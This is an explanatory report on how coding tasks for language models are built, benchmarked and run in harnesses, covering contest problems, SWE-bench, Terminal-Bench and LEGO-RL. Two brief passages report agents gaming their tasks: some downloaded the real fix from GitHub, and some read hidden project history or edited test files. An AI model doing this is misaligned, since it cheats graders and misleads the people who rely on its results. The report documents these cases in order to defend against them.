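1. GPT-4o read each problem and rated it from 1 to 5 on five aspects of difficulty. The algorithmic thinking required counted for 45% of the total and the difficulty of writing the code for 35%. The researchers averaged three such ratings.
2. A small model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family made four attempts at each problem in a sample. The researchers used its success rates to decide which ratings counted as easy, medium and hard.
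3. They removed every problem rated below 2.5. When they tried this on LiveCodeBench, it cut 30% of all the problems but more than 65% of the easy ones.

They then trained two copies of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, one on MicroCoder and the other on DeepCoder, a widely used set of contest problems. Both copies made 8 attempts per problem. When trained with DAPO, the MicroCoder copy solved 40.7% of recent LiveCodeBench problems and the DeepCoder copy solved 36.3%. With plain GRPO, the gap was smaller, 35.9% against 33.9%.

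Most of the improvement under DAPO came from medium problems, where the score was 41.3% instead of 32.2%. On hard problems, it was 12.2% instead of 10.0%. This roughly matches the pass-rate calculation, since a model that makes only 8 attempts at a problem will rarely produce both correct and incorrect answers on the hardest ones.

MicroCoder's problems are also newer and come from different places, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty. Li, Lv and colleagues tested that effect more directly by applying their filter to two existing sets and changing nothing else. With an 8-billion-parameter model, filtering raised the score from 31.4% to 33.1% for one set and from 29.7% to 31.4% for the other. Difficulty filtering alone therefore added about 1.7 points, and much of MicroCoder's 4.4-point lead probably came from the new problems.

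The researchers also conclude that MicroCoder's advantage grows with model size, but they report a lead over DeepCoder of 2.3 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, 4.4 for the 4-billion one and 2.6 for a 14-billion one.

This makes recent, difficult problems worth more to a buyer than a larger set of old ones. It also means difficulty has to be measured against a particular model, so a supplier can't choose the level once and sell the same problems for years.

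### Contest problems in 2026

Training recipes published in 2026 show that labs still used contest problems after they could train on repositories. Microsoft AI collected 160,000 contest problems for MAI-Thinking-1, nearly ten times as many as DeepSeek had listed for R1. They cover 17 programming languages, and each has tests, time and memory limits, and a reference solution that Microsoft checked against the tests. Some came from outside vendors, which is direct evidence that at least one large company was still paying for this kind of task, although Microsoft doesn't say how many it bought or at what price.

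Old problems can also be rewritten and reused. The training recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) has a separate reinforcement learning stage for contest programming. Nearly a third of the problems in that stage come from real contests, mostly from Codeforces. Others are rewritten versions of problems from APPS and similar collections, with new tests designed to catch wrong solutions. These changes address the originals' age and weak tests, two of the main reasons they had lost value.

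At NVIDIA, contest problems improved a small model more through fine-tuning on worked solutions than through reinforcement learning. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) gathered 22,000 problems and fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million solutions written by a stronger one. This raised its single-attempt score on the 2025 IOI from 130 points to 280. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 291.

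The shortage of suitable problems may be part of the reason. Only about 4,000 of the 22,000 had reliable tests, and after the team removed those that were slow to grade and set some aside for validation, 2,847 remained for training. The run was also short, with the best version appearing after 39 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. The result shows that a lab with access to a stronger model can gain a lot from contest problems without reinforcement learning, but the experiment was too limited to show that reinforcement learning on them has stopped working.

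Ficek and colleagues also ran a larger model on the 2026 IOI problems during the contest, under the human contestants' limits on time and submissions. It scored 535.4 out of 600, and the best human scored 498.27. For the contest, the system wrote up to 1,800 programs per problem and used the scores of earlier submissions to improve later ones. In single attempts at the previous year's problems, the same model earned 59.4% of the points. Training depends on how often single attempts succeed, and by that measure contest problems were still hard enough to be useful for training.

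Contest problems may even help with repository work. Microsoft AI trained a specialist model for software engineering and tool use, mainly on tasks built from real repositories, but also included mathematics, science and contest problems. It found that these problems made training more stable and improved the model's performance on software engineering tasks with many steps. Training on software engineering and tool use neither helped nor hurt performance on the single-answer problems.

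The finding covers the whole mixture, so the mathematics questions may have contributed more to the result than the contest problems did. It also comes from one lab and one model. But it gives a lab that only cares about large codebases a reason to keep buying algorithm problems, if they are hard enough for its current model.

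## Bug fixes in real repositories, 2023 to 2025

SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago released in October 2023, tests whether a model can work in someone else's code, which contest problems don't require. The researchers could build tasks from existing pull requests because a pull request and the issue it resolves often contain nearly everything a task needs.

### How a pull request became a task

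Jimenez and colleagues built the tasks in four steps:

1. They downloaded about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects, including the web framework Django and the plotting library matplotlib.
2. They kept the ones that the project had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. About 11,400 remained.
3. They split each pull request in two. The changes to test files became part of the grader, and the rest became the reference solution. The prompt was the text of the issue, plus any comments from before the programmer started on the fix, since later comments might give away the answer.
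4. They restored the project to its state before the change, installed it, and ran the tests with and without the reference solution. They kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. They also dropped tasks whose tests called a function or class that the reference solution had introduced, because a model could hardly guess its name.

The researchers kept about one pull request in forty. Nobody had to write a prompt, a solution or a test, but the researchers had to work out by hand which Python version and packages each release of each project needed.

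The test runs in the last step also identified each task's fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

### One issue from report to verdict

A user of Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, reported that it crashed on a data file containing the command `read serr 1 2`. The file was in a format called QDP. The QDP program itself accepts commands in upper or lower case, but Astropy recognised only upper case. The cause was this pattern for matching text:

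```python
_command_re = r"READ [TS]ERR(\s+[0-9]+)+"
```

Jimenez and colleagues gave the issue to Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, along with the file that the human programmer had edited. Claude 2 found the right line and changed it to this:

```python
_command_re = r"read [ts]err(\s+[0-9]+)+"
```

With the patch, Astropy would recognise lower-case commands but reject the upper-case ones that had always worked. The patch failed the grader's one fail-to-pass test and some of its eight pass-to-pass tests, so the attempt failed. The human programmer had left the pattern alone and told Python to ignore case when matching. That fix also made Astropy accept a lower-case "no", the format's marker for a missing value, though the issue hadn't mentioned this.

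Claude 2 did better when the obvious edit was also safe. For example, a matplotlib user wanted two settings to accept 1 and 0 in place of `True` and `False`. Claude 2 added those values to the two relevant conditions, and its patch passed all the tests.

### Why the first scores were so low

Claude 2 scored highest in the original SWE-bench experiment, solving 1.96% of the tasks. GPT-4, which could already solve most of HumanEval, attempted a random quarter of the SWE-bench tasks and solved none. The grading program could apply only 85 of GPT-4's 573 patches to the code.

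The models had no tools in this experiment. A keyword search selected files that seemed relevant to the issue, and the model had to write the whole patch in one reply without running any code. In almost half of the tasks, a search limited to 27,000 tokens of code found none of the files that needed editing. But when the researchers supplied the right files, Claude 2's score rose only to 4.8%, so most of its failures had some other cause.

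One cause of the low scores was the amount of code in the prompt. Raising the limit from 13,000 tokens to 50,000 brought in more of the right files, but Claude 2's score fell from 1.96% to 1.22%. Cutting the right files down to the lines around the human's edits raised its score from 4.8% to 5.9%.

That still left 94% of the tasks unsolved, and many of the edits were too small. Even when given the right files, Claude 2 added about 4 lines per patch on average, while human programmers had added 12, and it rarely changed more than one file. Of the 1,078 Claude 2 patches that the researchers sorted by test results, 907 fixed none of the failing tests, and 436 of those 907 also broke something that had worked.

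Claude 2 solved only 2.2% of the tasks when allowed to rewrite whole files instead of writing patches, so the unfamiliar patch format doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle.

With scores this low, the tasks would have been of little use for reinforcement learning in 2023, just as contest problems had been of little use in 2021. Supervised fine-tuning was possible, and Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned an open model on pairs of issues and pull requests they had gathered from other projects. The model solved 4.0% of the tasks when given the right files, not far behind Claude 2, but 0.7% when given files from the keyword search. Its training examples had included only files that needed changing, so it had learned to edit every file it saw.

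### How OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified

Some of the failures were caused by flaws in the benchmark. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. A user had noticed that a function ignored its `copy` setting and asked whether they were missing something. The test passed only if the function warned that the setting would be removed, in the exact words the project's programmers had agreed on while discussing the pull request. The model couldn't see that discussion, so it had almost no chance of passing.

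OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track how well its models could work autonomously, which it treats as a safety question. Faults like this one would make the models look less capable than they were. OpenAI hired 93 developers who knew Python to review 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the issue was too vague and on whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed any task that at least one reviewer rated 2 or 3 on either question.

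The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these and other faults. It admits that this probably threw out some good tasks, since a single strict reviewer could veto one. It then chose 500 of the remaining tasks, keeping as many of the longest as it could and picking the rest at random. It also worked with the SWE-bench researchers on new grading software that runs each task in a container, because faulty installations had caused correct patches to fail.

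GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original. The new set has a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as would be expected if the reviewers had mostly removed impossible tasks.

The process needed about 5,100 expert reviews to produce 500 tasks. Collecting tasks from GitHub was easy, but checking which were fair took a lot of skilled labour. A lab that trained on the unfiltered tasks might penalise its model for correct work.

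### How small the tasks were

The reviewers also estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, compared these estimates with the size of the human fixes:

| Estimated time | Share of tasks | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |
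| Over 4 hours | 3 tasks | not given |

The filtering had made the benchmark easier in this respect. Reviewers thought 78% of the original tasks would take less than an hour, compared with over 90% of the ones OpenAI kept.

The time estimates may be too low. METR had engineers fix four of the tasks in the shortest group, which took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, according to Brand and Denain. Four tasks are too few to be sure, and the engineers may not have known the projects well.

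The amount of code to write had barely grown since 2021, but the model had to search and understand more existing code before writing it. The average fix in the shortest group is about as long as a typical solution in MBPP, Google's set of beginner problems.

### The rise to 80.9%

Much of the early improvement came from better harnesses. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier set of 300 tasks, GPT-4's score ranged from 2.7% with an early search-based system to 28.3% with one called CodeR.

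GPT-4o scored 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Early in 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 62.3%, or 70.2% with a custom harness. The best score stood at 80.9% in late 2025 and had risen from 74.9% in about six months, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February 2026, after an audit found faulty tests and contamination.

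These scores are only roughly comparable. *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI's page on how it runs the benchmark, notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Leaving out a few tasks probably matters little, since one model's score changed by 0.1 points when Epoch AI excluded 16 of them. The harness matters much more. A 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 33% with Epoch AI's tools and 57.6% in DeepSeek's own test with a different harness.

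Contamination is harder to correct for. Jimenez and colleagues found that Claude 2 did about as well on issues from 2023 as on older ones, which suggests it wasn't relying on memorized answers. Later models had more opportunity to train on the answers, because the tasks never changed and the fixes were public.

Even so, the rise was so large that contamination probably doesn't explain most of it. The rise also made repository tasks useful for reinforcement learning, which needs tasks that a model solves some of the time. A model that solves a third or a half of repository tasks probably solves many of the others occasionally. DeepSeek's use of 8,000 bug-fixing tasks for R1, released in January 2025, is consistent with this timing.

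### What SWE-bench left out

Brand and Denain report that 87% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are bug fixes, 9% are feature requests and 4% involve reorganising existing code. Nearly half come from Django, and half date from 2020 or earlier. All are in Python and come from well-known public projects, whereas most professional programmers work on private code that a model has not been trained on.

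The way the researchers collected the tasks partly explains this. A pull request that resolves a specific issue and comes with its own tests is likely to be a small, isolated fix. OpenAI's reviewers then removed the vague issues, which made the grading fairer. But the benchmark no longer tested the ability to work out what a vague request means, which is a large part of a programmer's job.

Some critics also think the benchmark is too easy because many of the issues suggest a fix. Brand and Denain disagree, since real bug reports often suggest one too and many projects ask for it. They seem right about bug reports, but high scores on such issues are weak evidence that a model can handle problems nobody has diagnosed yet.

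Researchers soon extended the method to other languages. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) has 617 tasks from 17 JavaScript libraries for web interfaces, maps, diagrams and similar visual work. Each task has an image in the issue or the tests, such as a screenshot of a broken page layout. In 69 tasks, the grader compares screenshots pixel by pixel. Of the 617 tasks, 44% would likely take a developer more than an hour, compared with 22% in the original SWE-bench.

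The best system solved 12.2% of the test tasks. Several harnesses that did well on SWE-bench depended on Python. One of them, Agentless, solved none of the practice tasks until Yang and colleagues spent 15 hours writing a JavaScript version of the component that reads the code's structure. It then solved at most 6.2% of the test tasks. The images explain only part of the difficulty. When the researchers withheld them on the practice tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score with another harness fell from 16% to 13%.

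ByteDance's *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) covered more languages, with 1,632 tasks in Java, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go, Rust, C and C++. The tasks come from 39 repositories, but each task changes only one.

With the OpenHands harness, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 52.2% of the Python tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but its scores in the new languages ranged from 21.9% in Java down to 2.2% in TypeScript. This is partly because the new tasks were harder. Reviewers expected 37% of them to take an hour or more, compared with 9% of the Python tasks. But even on tasks expected to take 15 minutes or less, it solved 72% in Python and between 3% and 48% in the other languages. Harnesses designed for Python are probably part of the reason, since a different harness raised the TypeScript score from 2.2% to 11.2%. Models also did much worse when the human fix changed more than one file.

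These results gave labs a reason to want tasks in more languages and with larger changes, because skill at small Python fixes did not carry over well. Such tasks were slow to make. ByteDance needed about a year and 68 outside reviewers to produce *Multi-SWE-bench*. It also released 4,723 tasks for reinforcement learning, made in the same way but without human review. Reviewers had removed about a third of the benchmark's candidate tasks, so a similar share of the training tasks may be faulty.

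## Harnesses, the software between model and code, 2024 to 2026

In the first SWE-bench experiment, a model had to write its whole patch in one reply, without running any code. By 2024, researchers were letting models work in a loop:

1. The harness sends the model the task, some instructions and a description of the tools it can use.
2. The model replies with a command, usually after some reasoning.
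3. The harness runs the command in the container and adds the output to the conversation.
4. The harness sends the longer conversation back, and the model chooses its next command.

The loop ends when the model submits its work or reaches a limit on steps, time, tokens or money. The model only produces text, and the harness does everything else. A model working this way is called an agent.

### A bug fix in six steps

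The Astropy bug from SWE-bench shows what the loop adds. Claude 2 made the program accept lower-case commands but broke the upper-case ones, and it had no way to find out. An agent might handle the same bug like this:

1. It writes a short script that loads a file containing `read serr 1 2`, and runs it. The harness returns the crash message.
2. It searches the project for `READ` and gets back a file name and a line number.
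3. It opens that part of the file and sees that the pattern accepts only upper case.
4. It changes the pattern to lower case, as Claude 2 did, and runs the script again. The script now works.
5. It runs the project's existing tests for this file format. Some fail, because upper-case commands no longer work.
6. It restores the old pattern, tells Python to ignore case, and reruns the script and the tests. Everything passes, so it submits the change.

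The agent still can't see the grader's tests, so it may have missed something. But step 5 gave it a chance to catch the mistake that Claude 2 submitted.

### What SWE-agent changed

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, built a harness around the weaknesses of the models of the time. Models struggled with the ordinary Linux shell, which has no simple command for changing a few lines of a file and often gives no feedback after an edit. SWE-agent kept the shell and added some tools:

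- Its search commands return at most 50 results. If there are more, they ask for a narrower search.
- Its file viewer shows 100 numbered lines at a time.
- Its edit command replaces a range of lines and displays the result. It rejects edits that introduce syntax errors.
- It shortens all but the last five command outputs to one line each, so that old output doesn't fill the conversation.

On SWE-bench Lite, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.7% of the tasks when it had to write a patch in one reply, 11.0% when it worked in a loop with a plain shell, and 18.0% with SWE-agent. The loop therefore added 8.3 points, and SWE-agent's special tools added another 7.0. The SWE-agent paper's summary reports a gain of 10.7 points from the tools, but in that comparison only SWE-agent had a worked example in its prompt. The gain is 7.0 points when both setups have the example and 9.0 when neither does.

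Removing the edit command lowered the score most, to 10.3%. Adding some tools did harm, such as a search tool that showed results one at a time. The model scored 12.0% with it and 15.7% with no special search tool, because it tended to step through every result until it used up its budget or context window. With only 300 tasks, differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

### Do stronger models need simpler harnesses?

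Other designs gave the model less freedom or more tools. *SWE-MILE* (2026) describes Agentless as replacing the open-ended loop with a fixed sequence of finding the faulty code, repairing it and checking the repair. Agentless was competitive with the agents of its time. OpenHands, an extensible platform with a large set of tools, also became the usual platform for collecting training data. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) lists four public collections of trajectories that all come from OpenHands.

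The SWE-agent team later released the much simpler mini-SWE-agent. According to SWE-bench (2025), the agent's main component has fewer than 100 lines of code and its only tool is bash, the standard Linux shell. The SWE-bench website uses mini-SWE-agent as the common harness for comparing models.

So the team that had found a plain shell inadequate in 2024 was using one again in 2025. Models had probably become better at using it. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) found that ready-made tools helped models that were weak at bash, while models good at bash solved more tasks, at lower cost, with bash alone. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 without its file-editing tools and, separately, without the shell. Neither change moved its score by more than one task out of 45.

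A simple harness can still cause trouble on long tasks. mini-SWE-agent never shortens the conversation, and 11 of 45 attempts with a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, ended because the conversation grew too long for the model to read. The model also failed most of those tasks in other harnesses, so the effect on the score was small.

Evidence also suggests that careful harness design still improves results. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a harness that was tuned automatically for one setting of GPT-5.4 and also raised the scores of five other models or settings by 2.3 to 10.1 points. But *TransHarness* (2026) reports that a harness tuned by a different method improved on one set of tasks and did worse on another, so some tuning probably only fits the harness to the test.

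### One model in several harnesses

A model's coding score also depends on its harness, which controls what information the model receives, which commands it can run and when it has to stop. For example, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product.

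Gaps like this are hard to interpret, because most come from single runs and a model rarely gets the same score twice. Liu and Han cite a study in which ten runs of one unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. Some apparent harness effects also come from faulty installation. In another study they cite, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

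Liu and Han therefore ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, an open-source product, and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. They kept the agents offline, because in early runs with web access 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the real fix from GitHub. Four of the models attempted 447 of the easier tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Where a cell has two numbers, the second is a repeat:

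| Harness | Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 95.1% | 82.7%, 84.0% | 78.2% | 69.7% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 93.1% | 82.7%, 80.9% | 79.3% | 71.5%, 70.3% |
| OpenCode | 93.4% | 82.9%, 84.3% | 70.1% | 66.6% |

Most of these differences are small, and no harness is best for every model. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harness changed the outcome of 13%, the same as rerunning the model, while switching model changed 26%. OpenCode showed larger differences. It was 8 to 9 points behind with Qwen3.8-27B, but 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

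*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with three open models on a repaired version of that benchmark. Across three harnesses, GLM-5.3 scored between 95.6% and 96.6%, and Kimi K3 between 96.0% and 97.7%. Inkling, the weakest of the three, ranged from 84.1% to 91.6%. This fits the idea that weaker models depend more on the harness, although the other two scored so close to 100% that their results had little room to vary.

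Harnesses can differ more in cost than in score. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much to run in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in tasks solved. But a harness with shorter instructions isn't always cheaper. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and used more tokens in total in mini-SWE-agent.

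*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports a much larger gap. In tests of two models on 50 tasks, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, another open-source harness, while pass rates differed by at most 8 points. But the paper's figures imply that Goose used only about 750 tokens per step with one of the models. That seems too low for a harness that resends its instructions and the conversation at each step, so much of the gap may come from how the two harnesses count tokens.

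### Limits on time, steps and tokens

Harnesses also set limits, such as how long a single reply can be, and these explain some of the differences in score. OpenCode's poor result with Qwen3.8-27B seems to come from its limit on reply length. When Claude Code cut off a reply, it prompted the model to continue. OpenCode didn't, so 34 attempts ended when a reply was cut off, and 33 of them failed. Successful attempts on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 with a higher limit, which suggests that the limit mattered, but the increase could still be chance.

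Dan and colleagues gave each attempt 50 minutes and graded whatever patch existed at the deadline. Gemini 3.8 Flash ran out of time on 78 tasks but still passed 65 of them. Its score would have been much lower under a harness that discarded unfinished work.

In Vats and Golev's comparison, OpenHands had a limit of 40 steps per attempt, and 6 of the 50 attempts with each model failed because they reached it. OpenCode had no step limit, but 5 attempts with one model and 10 with the other reached the 15-minute time limit.

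Raising the limits may not help much, because agents that fail have usually been going wrong for a long time. With SWE-agent, 93% of successful attempts finished before using up the $4 budget. Dan and colleagues found that a typical failed attempt contained 1.6 to 2 times as much model-written text as a successful one.

### Terminal-Bench and Harbor

Once a model can run commands, its tasks needn't be limited to changing a repository. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark that Terminal-Bench's *News* page dates to May 2025, tests whatever an agent can do from a command line, such as compiling old software, training a small model or configuring a server. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes the parts of a task, which in the current format are laid out roughly like this:

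```text
task/
  instruction.md   what the agent has to do
  task.toml        settings, including time limits
  environment/     files for building the container
  tests/           the grader
  solution/        a reference solution
```

The agent works inside the container, and the tests then check the result. They don't care which commands the agent used.

Harbor, the framework that runs these tasks, starts the containers, runs the agent, grades the result and saves the trajectory. The harness and the model are separate settings in its run command, so an evaluator can change one and keep the other. *FACET* (2026) describes Harbor as a common format for packaging tasks, running agents and collecting attempts. A supplier can therefore build a task once, and a lab can use it for testing or training.

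Terminal-Bench 2.0 had 89 tasks. Version 2.1 repaired 28 of them, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. Some depended on outside software that had since changed, some had limits too tight for a valid solution to finish, and some had instructions that didn't match the tests. GPT-6 Astra, in OpenAI's Codex harness, scored 87.4% on version 2.1 in September 2026.

Terminal-Bench has its own simple harness, Terminus 2, which sends the model's keystrokes to a terminal. On the version 2.1 leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in Codex and 78.2% in Terminus 2. Claude Fable 5 scored 83.1% in Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2, a difference within the margin of error.

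Terminal-Bench 3.0 is much harder. In its first published results, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.4% and Claude Fable 5 scored 33.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since.

### Models in unfamiliar harnesses

A model can learn habits during training that suit one harness and cause problems in another. Thangarajah and colleagues ran open models on SWE-bench Verified in four harnesses, before and after fine-tuning. These two had been fine-tuned on trajectories from OpenHands:

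| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, original | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, fine-tuned by Nebius | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, original | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned by SWE-Lego | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |

Fine-tuning added 24.5 points to the Nebius model's score in OpenHands but only 6.4 in mini-SWE-agent. The SWE-Lego model did worse than the original in OpenCode because it wrote its commands in a format that OpenCode couldn't parse.

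Thangarajah and colleagues attribute these gaps to fine-tuning, since the original models varied less between harnesses. This explanation is only partly convincing, because even before fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored 29.0% in OpenHands and 8.0% in mini-SWE-agent. The SWE-Lego version also gained more in mini-SWE-agent than in the harness it was trained for.

They then fine-tuned a related model on 576 successful attempts made in Claude Code. Its score rose by 10.0 points in Claude Code, 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode. They see the gains in all three as evidence that the model learned a general planning skill, but the gains were much smaller outside Claude Code, the harness that supplied the training data, and the OpenCode gain amounts to only eight tasks.

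This probably affects what labs want to buy. A trajectory contains one harness's commands and formats, so it may be worth less to a lab that uses another. A container with tests can work with any harness, and a lab can collect new trajectories from it whenever its harness or model changes.

### LEGO-RL and training in product harnesses

If users will run a model in a particular product, a lab has good reason to train it there. However, products such as Claude Code weren't designed for training. They shorten or rewrite the conversation as they go, but reinforcement learning requires the exact tokens the model produced and the exact text it was responding to. Researchers used to work around this by writing their own agent loop for training, which might differ from the product's.

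Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, describe a framework from Huawei and the Chinese University of Hong Kong that leaves the harness unchanged. It came out in August 2026 and uses Harbor to run the tasks:

1. The harness starts in a fresh container, with the project's later history hidden and network access restricted.
2. Each request from the harness to the model goes through a proxy, a program in between that records the exact tokens and their probabilities.
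3. The tests grade the attempt, and the model learns from groups of eight attempts, much as in GRPO. The training software leaves out attempts that failed because of a technical fault.

The restrictions in the first step were necessary because, before the team added its defences, agents read the project's history in 4.6% to 20.5% of attempts and edited test files in 2.4% to 19.4%.

The team trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, separately in each of three harnesses. The scores are for SWE-bench Verified:

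| Harness | Before training | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 64.0% | 70.4% |
| Claude Code | 62.4% | 68.2% |
| OpenCode | 57.2% | 66.6% |

The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the team tested the model repeatedly on the same benchmark and reported the highest score. In OpenHands, the last of 26 tests gave 68.6%. Each result also comes from a single training run.

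Training tasks had to be the right difficulty. Du and colleagues started with about 37,000 repository tasks, removed the faulty ones, and kept 2,699 that another model had solved in one to three of four attempts. In a smaller experiment, training on randomly chosen tasks produced no improvement, because a model had never solved 73% of them and had solved another 13% every time.

The trained model worked more carefully. In OpenHands, the share of attempts in which it reread a file after changing it rose from 74% to 98%, and the average attempt grew from 47 steps to 83. Such long attempts make training slow. DeepSeek had blamed slow grading for how little reinforcement learning it did on software tasks for R1, but in LEGO-RL, where an attempt took about 15 minutes on average, the agent's own work accounted for 91% of that time and the tests for only 4%.

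Du and colleagues compared KAT-Coder, a coding model from the Chinese company Kuaishou, with the model it was built from, though they didn't test whether a model trained in one harness keeps its gains in another. KAT-Coder scored 3.4 points higher in Claude Code, the harness its developers had reported results for, and 0.4 points lower in OpenHands. Du and colleagues take this difference as a sign that gains depend on the harness. But their table also shows a gain of 4.2 points in OpenCode, so the improvement carried over to one of the other two harnesses.

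Training a model with several versions of a harness may help it keep its gains in other harnesses. *Harness-S* (2026) describes a model that learned from attempts in variants of one harness and kept its advantage in Claude Code and another outside harness, though it scored lower there than in the original harness.

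## Turning repositories into training environments, 2024 to 2026

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 carefully checked repository tasks, but labs needed far more for training. A lab that trained on those 500 could no longer use them to measure its model. If each reinforcement learning update used 50 tasks, the set would also run out after 10 updates, whereas Microsoft AI trains its models for thousands. Training for that long would repeat the same bugs, nearly half of them in Django, and the model could memorise the fixes.

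Most of the 500 tasks would probably also be the wrong difficulty. LEGO-RL kept only about 7% of its repository tasks after filtering, and the same rate would leave about 36 of the 500.

### Why old projects are hard to run

GitHub has millions of other pull requests. The difficulty is getting each project to run as it did when the programmer made the change, with the same versions of all the software it relied on.

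*EnvAgent* (Cheng, Low and colleagues, 2026) explains why setting up a repository's software environment is hard to automate. Projects scatter their installation requirements across README files, package lists, build scripts and comments, which may be incomplete or contradict one another. A project may list its Python packages but leave out a system library that one of them needs. Two libraries may need incompatible versions of a third. Upgrading a package may fix one error and cause another, so often the only option is to try a fix, read the error and try again.

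An environment can start without errors and still be set up incorrectly. For example, some projects silently skip tests when an optional package is missing, and a grader that relied on those tests would check nothing.

Cheng and colleagues developed a team of model agents that plan an installation, run it and diagnose the errors. They compared this system with the general coding agents Codex and Claude Code, using the same models for all of them. The specialised system built working environments for an average of 43.5 out of 54 repositories, compared with 23.5 for the general agents, but it used two to ten times as many tokens.

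A separate problem is unreliable tests, which pass on one run and fail on the next with the same code, usually because they contact an outside service or depend on tiny rounding differences. In reinforcement learning, such a test makes the model's reward partly random. Finding these tests takes many runs. If a test fails 5% of the time, five runs have a 23% chance of exposing it, while 50 runs have a 92% chance.

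Storing the environments is another difficulty. A lab keeps each one as a container image, a saved copy of the project and its software from which it can start any number of containers. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), by the KwaiKAT Team at Kuaishou, describes images so large that they filled about 95% of the disk space on the machines running them. The machines constantly deleted old images to make room, which slowed everything down and caused 6% to 7% of attempts to time out. The team began deleting images early if training was unlikely to need them again soon. Disk use fell to about 60%, and fewer than 1% of attempts timed out.

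### Mining tasks and inserting bugs

SWE-Gym, from 2024, was an early public set of repository tasks for training. It took its tasks from real projects, much as SWE-bench had, and used environments set up by hand, which limited it to a small number of repositories.

SWE-smith, from 2025, avoids much of the installation work by inserting bugs into working code. It starts with a project that already installs and passes its tests, then changes the code so that some tests fail, and the model has to fix the code. The original code serves as the reference solution, and the tests that broke become the fail-to-pass tests. One installation can supply many tasks this way, which also saves storage. However, artificial bugs may not resemble the mistakes programmers make, and no user has reported them, so the prompt has to come from another source.

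R2E-Gym and SWE-rebench, also from 2025, automated the mining of real changes instead. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, who work at the cloud company Nebius, built their set like this:

1. They downloaded about 450,000 pull requests linked to issues, from more than 30,000 mostly Python repositories. They kept those that the project had merged, that resolved a single issue, that included tests and that changed no more than 15 files. About 153,400 remained.
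2. They grouped the tasks by project version, so that tasks from the same version could share an installation. A language model read the README and setup files and wrote up to three installation recipes. If a recipe failed, the model read the error log and revised it.
3. They ran the tests before and after the human fix, as in SWE-bench. This left 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories.
4. A second model rated each task on how clear the issue was, how hard the fix was and whether the tests were fair.

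About 14% of the filtered pull requests became tasks, compared with 20% in SWE-bench, where people had worked out the installations by hand. The automated method found a working installation recipe for only 31% of repositories, but it covered nearly 300 times as many repositories as SWE-bench.

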